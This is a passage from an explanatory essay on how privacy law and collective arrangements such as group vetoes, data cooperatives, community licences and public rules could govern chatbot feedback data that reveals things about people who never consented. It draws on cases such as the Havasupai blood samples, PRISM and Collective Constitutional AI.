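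California's wiretapping law is more useful to these plaintiffs than federal law because it generally requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, while federal law usually requires it from only one person. But both laws protect people whose words someone intercepted. The sister might have a claim if the user uploaded a secret recording of a phone call with her. But if the user typed out her diagnosis from memory, no one intercepted her words, and the only parties to the chat were the user and the company.

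She would also have difficulty with other claims under American law. The traditional claim for disclosing private facts requires publicity, which means telling the public at large or enough people that the fact is likely to become public. Storing a diagnosis in a training dataset doesn't meet that test. The claim would be more plausible if the model repeated her name and illness to many users.

Liu and colleagues observe that even when regulators act, the remedies nearly always go to customers. Their example is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Ring, whose staff had watched customers' videos without consent. The neighbours and delivery workers in those videos also had no control over them, but were not Ring's customers.

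### Conclusions that identify nobody

Suppose the chatbot company reports that 80% of the church members who rated answers preferred an answer that encouraged marriage to outsiders. The GDPR covers the 300 members' individual ratings as long as the members remain identifiable, and it covers a prediction about Ruth. It doesn't cover the 80% figure, which is anonymous information because it doesn't identify anyone. California's privacy law also excludes aggregate information about a group. In *Nowak*, the CJEU contrasted an exam, which is meant to assess a particular person, with a representative survey, which is meant to produce information independent of any one participant.

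Some laws restrict what people may do with such a finding. Discrimination law can stop an employer from rejecting applicants because of their religion, and the EU's AI Act bans certain systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group defined by age, disability or social or economic situation. Defamation law is little help. Courts generally let a member sue over a false statement about a group only if the group is so small that the statement points to that member, and a church with several hundred members is probably too large.

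These rules leave the company free to learn the pattern, sell it and apply it to the next person who mentions the church.

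## Would consent or control by groups work better?

No single member of Ruth's church could have kept the company from learning what members think about marriage to outsiders. If one of the 240 raters who preferred the encouraging answer had refused to take part, the share preferring it would have fallen only from 80% to 79.9%. The company drew a conclusion about Ruth even though she rated nothing. By deciding together, the members might have stopped the collection or set conditions for it. Some scholars and communities therefore want groups, or the public as a whole, to have a say over data that people now give away individually.

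### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people relate to one another, so they can apply what one person's data reveals to everyone with the same features. The law mostly treats collection as a deal between a company and one person, and gives that person rights over their own data. Viljoen thinks these rights can't represent all the interests at stake, because much of the benefit and harm reaches people outside the deal.

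Her main example is a system that recognises gang tattoos. In one version, the authorities photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in prison, and police later use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right to refuse would probably protect both men, because Adam would use it. In another version, Adam regrets his time in a gang and posts the photograph on a website for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping it will help identify other members. He has consented and approves of the purpose, so giving him stronger rights would not prevent Ben's detention.

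In a shorter essay, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen calls the relation between a person and a data collector "vertical" and the relations between people whom the data connects "horizontal". She points out that one person normally can't consent on another's behalf, although data collection often works as if they could. About 270,000 Facebook users installed an app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained the profiles of about 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed it.

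Viljoen's alternative is to judge a use of data by whether it creates or worsens unequal relations, such as exploitation or domination. A use that does so would be unacceptable even if everyone affected consented, and a use that makes people more equal might be acceptable, or even compulsory, without their consent. She wants democratic institutions to make these judgements.

The argument fits the 65-year-old newcomer better than the sister with Huntington's disease. The company predicts the newcomer's tastes from thousands of other people's ratings. The sister's interest is in a particular sentence about her, and an individual right could protect that interest if she knew about the conversation.

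### Four ways to share control

Proposals for collective control differ in who makes the decisions:

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to collect the data? | Who decides how to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company, after hearing from the group | The company |
| Group veto | The group's representatives can refuse | The company, unless the representatives set conditions |
| Bargaining intermediary | A trust, cooperative or union, on behalf of its members | The company and the intermediary, by contract |
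| Public rules on use | The company and the people who supply the data | A legislature or regulator sets limits for everyone |

Intermediaries differ in who controls them. Trustees have a legal duty to act for the people they represent, while the members of a cooperative own it and vote on its policies. A union would suit paid annotators, who could bargain over both data and wages. All three negotiate over access, whereas the intermediary in the economic models would remove correlations from the data. The arrangements can also be combined. For example, a cooperative could negotiate within limits that a legislature has set.

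### Blood samples, medical records and Māori speech

The best-known US dispute over a group's data concerns the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona. Around 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected hundreds of blood samples from its members for diabetes research, according to a joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010). Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as highly taboo subjects for the Havasupai. Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, told The State Press that some of this research called the tribe's creation beliefs into question (*ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai Tribe over blood samples*, 2010). Such findings affect members who never gave blood as much as those who did.

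The lawsuit alleged a violation of the tribe's own "cultural and religious privacy", as well as harm to individual members, according to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. A court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the parties settled in April 2010. The university returned the samples and apologised, and 41 plaintiffs shared $700,000. The researcher who collected the samples denied any wrongdoing. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether a tribe can have privacy of its own. About two dozen published papers remained in circulation after the university returned the samples.

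In Iceland, one person's objection to the use of a relative's data succeeded. A 1998 law allowed for a national database of medical records that would include everyone who did not opt out. The company deCODE genetics planned to run it. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the authorities to leave out her late father's records. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't exercise his rights, but that she had an interest of her own because his records might reveal hereditary traits that she shared. The court also found that the law did too little to ensure that people in the database could not be identified. The project had other difficulties, and nobody ever built the database.

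The brother of the woman with Huntington's disease could use the same reasoning, since her diagnosis reveals his risk. But the ruling would be hard to extend to the newcomer, because a parent's medical record reveals information about a few relatives, while a rating reveals a little about everyone who resembles the rater. If each of them could object, any one of thousands of strangers could block the rating.

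Indigenous organisations have gone further and claimed collective authority over data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes them as a response to gaps in existing data standards. The principles are not binding, so a community needs a licence, a contract or a law to enforce them.

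Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, wrote a licence for its speech data based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. When companies wanted to buy its recordings, it refused and used the recordings to develop its own speech recognition. Te Hiku had a strong position because it held the recordings. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents related Indigenous languages of North America, forbids unauthorised data mining. According to *IKTRACE*, the project still had to demand in one case that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

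### Permission in PRISM and Community Alignment

Researchers building the main public preference datasets asked individual participants for permission. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Before starting, participants read a consent page and ticked a box. The page explained that the researchers would replace names with numerical codes and release the data publicly, and that participants could withdraw their data within 14 days of submitting it. A University of Oxford ethics committee had approved the study.

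This is much clearer than a thumbs-up button, but the consent page covered only the participant's own data. It had no instruction to avoid describing other people or to get those people's agreement first, although the task invited participants to discuss family and relationships. Kirk and colleagues call the conversations highly personal and say they covered workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Their software looked for email addresses and phone numbers, so it would have missed a description such as "my sister, a 38-year-old teacher". It flagged 167 texts by participants, and a manual check found no genuine personal information in them.

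PRISM's terms give some protection to people mentioned in the data. They forbid users from identifying anyone in the dataset or inferring sensitive information about them. Anyone included in the dataset can also ask to be removed, apparently even after the 14 days. A mentioned person could try this, but removal from the official version would not affect copies that researchers had already downloaded.

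Community Alignment is larger, with over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The 15,000 participants sometimes cited alongside the dataset took part in a separate survey by the same project. The annotators worked through a data-labelling platform and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. According to *PLURAL* (2026), the instructions encouraged them to discuss things that mattered to them, such as religion, family or relationships. The project also consulted an outside advisory group, which reviewed its plans and gave feedback on the design.

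The team also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This makes the data more statistically representative, but it gives nobody authority to represent others. A 40-year-old Brazilian woman in the sample provides information about women like her, but they never chose her to consent for them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in PRISM, calling participation "thin" because they could ask people for their views but couldn't give them power over the models that companies release.

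### What 1,002 Americans got to decide

A public process did shape a model's rules in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, invited 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and used software to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the share of each group g that agreed with it:

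$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose one group has 600 members and the other has 400. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 81% support overall but a GAC score of only 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement would fail.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That fairly describes the position of a small minority, but it is too simple for the two large groups, since either could block a statement. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agree with a statement, so it scores 0.76. If ten speakers of a minority language in the smaller group changed their votes from yes to no, the score would fall only to 0.74, and the statement would still pass.

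The researchers made several decisions themselves. They wrote the first 21 statements, chose the cut-off so that the resulting constitution had as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one, and reworded the statements for training. They also trained the public's model and a comparison model on the same human feedback data. The participants therefore influenced how a model should behave but had no say over whose conversations and ratings helped train it.

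The experiment still suggests that involving the public need not make a model worse. The public's model matched the comparison model in mathematics and language tests and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. A company could use a similar process to ask the public about feedback, such as whether a thumbs-up should send the whole conversation or only the rated reply.

### A stake in the model

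Two members of that team, Huang and Siddarth, had earlier suggested in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) that people who supply human feedback could receive an ownership stake or governance rights in return. They also suggested that non-profit data trusts could negotiate with AI companies when the data comes from a clearly defined group, such as a set of artists. They left the details to further research.

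Giving raters a stake would do little for third parties. The sibling who shared the sister's diagnosis in a conversation would get a vote, but the sister wouldn't. If more feedback earned a larger stake, the sibling would also have a new reason to share. Huang and Siddarth recognise a similar problem with paying individuals for their data, which would reward people for being online more.

Community licences are more developed, but the recent examples cover speech recordings, not preferences. They respond to a complaint, described in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), that researchers ask communities for intensive annotation work without giving them influence over the resulting models. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, lets people in developing countries use a dataset on much the same terms as an ordinary open licence. Users in high-income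 countries must also provide a benefit that the dataset's owner chooses, such as money, training or access to computers.

*NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) reports that only one dataset used the NOODL licence as of April 2026. The dataset contains recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. The people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski doubts that communities could easily enforce the benefit-sharing rule. He also notes that companies in China are exempt because the World Bank does not classify China as a high-income country.

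In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter licence, which they applied to recordings of eight speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language. Researchers and African companies can use the recordings for free. Other companies must pay, and the fees must go towards creating more data in the language.

The team projects that these fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, but its stated assumptions don't support this. Monthly fees would start at 1% of the original cost and rise by 20% each quarter. Over a year, the fees would total about 16% of the original cost, enough to record less than two more hours at the original price.

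### Two hundred raters and a mine

Suppose a language has 5,000 speakers, most of whom live in a valley where a mining company wants to dig. A chatbot company pays 200 of them to compare answers in the language. Their prompts are about land, illness and family, and a local reader would recognise many of the people mentioned even without names. The ratings also train the reward model to predict which arguments for and against the mine will convince speakers of the language, which the mining company would like to know before it negotiates.

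**Consultation** could improve the project at little expense. Speakers might warn that the phrase "the nurse in the upper village" identifies someone, or ask the company to leave out questions about the mine. But the company could ignore them, and speakers would have no remedy beyond publicity.

An elected language council with a **veto** could stop the project. But some speakers would keep using the ordinary chatbot and rating its replies, so the veto would have to bind the company and cover all feedback in the language. This is practical because software can usually recognise a language from text. A veto for a religious minority would be much harder to apply, because the company would have to find out each user's religion to know whose feedback to exclude.

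A **cooperative** could negotiate in more detail. It might allow training on the ratings but not on family conversations, charge a fee, and forbid the company to sell access to mining firms. It would have leverage that individuals lack, because the company can replace any one of its 200 raters with another of the 5,000 speakers. But nearly every speaker would need to join. If 4,900 joined and refused to take part, the company could still recruit the other 100 and estimate the group's opinion from their ratings. A random sample of 100 usually gives an estimate within ten percentage points, though this one might be less accurate because the 100 would not be a random sample.

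**Public rules** could ban anyone from using chatbot data to predict how a community will respond in a land negotiation. They would apply whether the data came from the 200 raters, ordinary users or the 100 who stayed out of the cooperative. But they wouldn't stop the company from storing the story about the nurse.

The council and the cooperative would not automatically protect the nurse either, because both represent speakers in general, who may be happy to trade her privacy for a better chatbot. She would need a separate right, or a rule that references to people mentioned by speakers are removed from the data before training.

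### Who belongs, and who speaks?

The valley's council would have to decide whether its members include people who moved away, children who understand the language but don't speak it, and outsiders who learned it at university. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports that at a 2025 session on African language data, Melissa Omino, one of NOODL's designers, distinguished language communities, who preserve a language, from data communities, who create datasets. The two groups can want different things. For example, a programmer may want a dataset to be widely used, while an elder may want to keep certain stories within the village.

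Group control can work without a perfect definition of membership. Tribes, unions and towns all make rules about who can vote, and people can challenge those rules. Defining membership by what the data reveals also helps. For example, residents could decide about data on the valley's land, and speakers abroad could share in decisions about data on the language. Group control works best where a group already has institutions, as the Havasupai did when they sued.

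Choosing representatives is harder. In the Dholuo workshops, the people who worked on the dataset decided, but they are a tiny fraction of the language's five million speakers. Okorie's *It's the NOODL License* (2025) describes extensive discussions with language-technology researchers, funders and legal scholars, who know the problem well but can't stand in for the speakers. Elections, short terms and published contracts would give representatives a better claim to speak for others. They would also cost money, which a small group might have to get from the company it is negotiating with.

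### Members who disagree

Some speakers would want to take part after the council had refused, and others would want to stay out after it had agreed. The second conflict is easier to resolve, because if a company needs each rater's consent as well as the group's permission, nobody has to rate anything just because the council agreed. Inferred persons still could not opt out, since other members' ratings would reveal the pattern.

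A speaker who wants to take part against the council's wishes has a stronger complaint, because a veto limits what people can do with their own opinions. Leaders could also use the veto to hide disagreement, as in Ruth's church. The veto could cover only pooled datasets, leaving members free to publish their views, talk to journalists and use a chatbot for themselves. It would then protect the group less, but leaders would find it harder to use for censorship.

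In a study of African language-technology groups, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns against treating each country in the Global South as if it had a single set of interests. The same applies to a valley of 5,000 people, some of whom might want jobs at the mine.

### Groups that exist only in a model

A reward model might group people by a mixture of sentence length, preference for bulleted lists and the time of day they use the chatbot. People who don't know they are a group can't elect a council, and anyone setting up a cooperative for them wouldn't know whom to invite. The groups may also change after the next round of training.

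An existing institution could act on their behalf. A regulator could require companies to test whether a model treats such clusters differently in ways that matter, such as giving one cluster worse medical advice. A company could also consult a randomly chosen panel of users about data, and the panel might happen to include members of the cluster. But it would speak for users in general, so it might not notice a problem that affects only one cluster. The newcomer belongs to this kind of group, and public rules are the only one of the four arrangements that would work without the group's members finding one another.

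### What refusing could cost

Speakers of a language who refuse to give feedback may get a worse chatbot. Rajab and colleagues count only about 61 hours of publicly available speech in isiXhosa, which more than nine million people speak. Other people's ratings may not make up for the missing feedback, since preferences learned from PRISM transferred badly to Community Alignment in the experiments on predicting strangers' choices. If a small group's preferences are unusual, other people's feedback would predict them less well, so refusing would protect the group better from prediction but also leave it with a model that serves it worse.

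Advocates of community control reply that refusing one company doesn't mean refusing the technology. Te Hiku built its own tools, and Omino says the communities she worked with do want to share, but the current form of openness harms them. A lack of control can also keep data out of use. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations, but could not release them because no suitable African-centred licence existed.

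That reply is more convincing for speech recognition than for chatbots. A small organisation can build a useful speech recogniser for one language, but it would struggle to match a leading company's general-purpose model. It could adapt an open model if it had enough money and skilled staff. Tarkowski also observes that large companies often reach African users before local developers can. While a group waits for better terms, its younger members may switch to an English-language chatbot, which collects their feedback anyway.

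### Limits that apply whoever consented

The main alternative to collective consent is to restrict what companies may infer from data or do with it, regardless of who agreed to its collection. Viljoen's test, which is based on how a use of data affects equality, points in this direction. Some existing laws already restrict sensitive inferences, and the economic research on data markets also recommends targeting harmful uses. Ben would gain more from a rule against detaining people because of a tattoo match than from any right that Adam could exercise. Similarly, a ban on using chat data to set insurance premiums would protect the newcomer without anyone having to work out which raters he resembles.

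Restrictions on actions are easier to enforce than restrictions on inferences. A model may not store a prediction such as "probably religious" anywhere an inspector could find it. But a regulator could test a chatbot or an insurer with pairs of invented customers who differ only in whether they mention a mosque, then compare the answers or prices. This test can't detect a company that passes predictions to someone else, so it would have to be combined with audits of what companies sell.

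A badly written rule could also block helpful uses, such as leaving pork out of recipes for someone who mentions a mosque. Regulators would need to distinguish answering a user's question from profiling the user for another purpose, and companies would dispute the distinction. Letting individuals veto inferences, as in Sun's insurance model, would keep some helpful uses, but only people who know how a company rates them could use the veto well.

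Licences can also limit use. Responsible AI Licenses, which date from 2018, prohibit particular kinds of misuse, and PRISM's terms forbid attempts to identify people. These restrictions bind only those who accept the terms, whereas a law would also cover a company that copied the data without permission.

Even good rules on how the company uses data would leave the sister's diagnosis in its records, where an employee or a thief might read it. The company would help her more by collecting ratings without the conversation, and no group would need to organise for that.

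Someone also has to decide which uses to forbid. The 5,000 speakers of a language have few votes in a national parliament, and lawmakers are unlikely to think of the mining company's interest in a reward model unless the speakers have a way to tell them.
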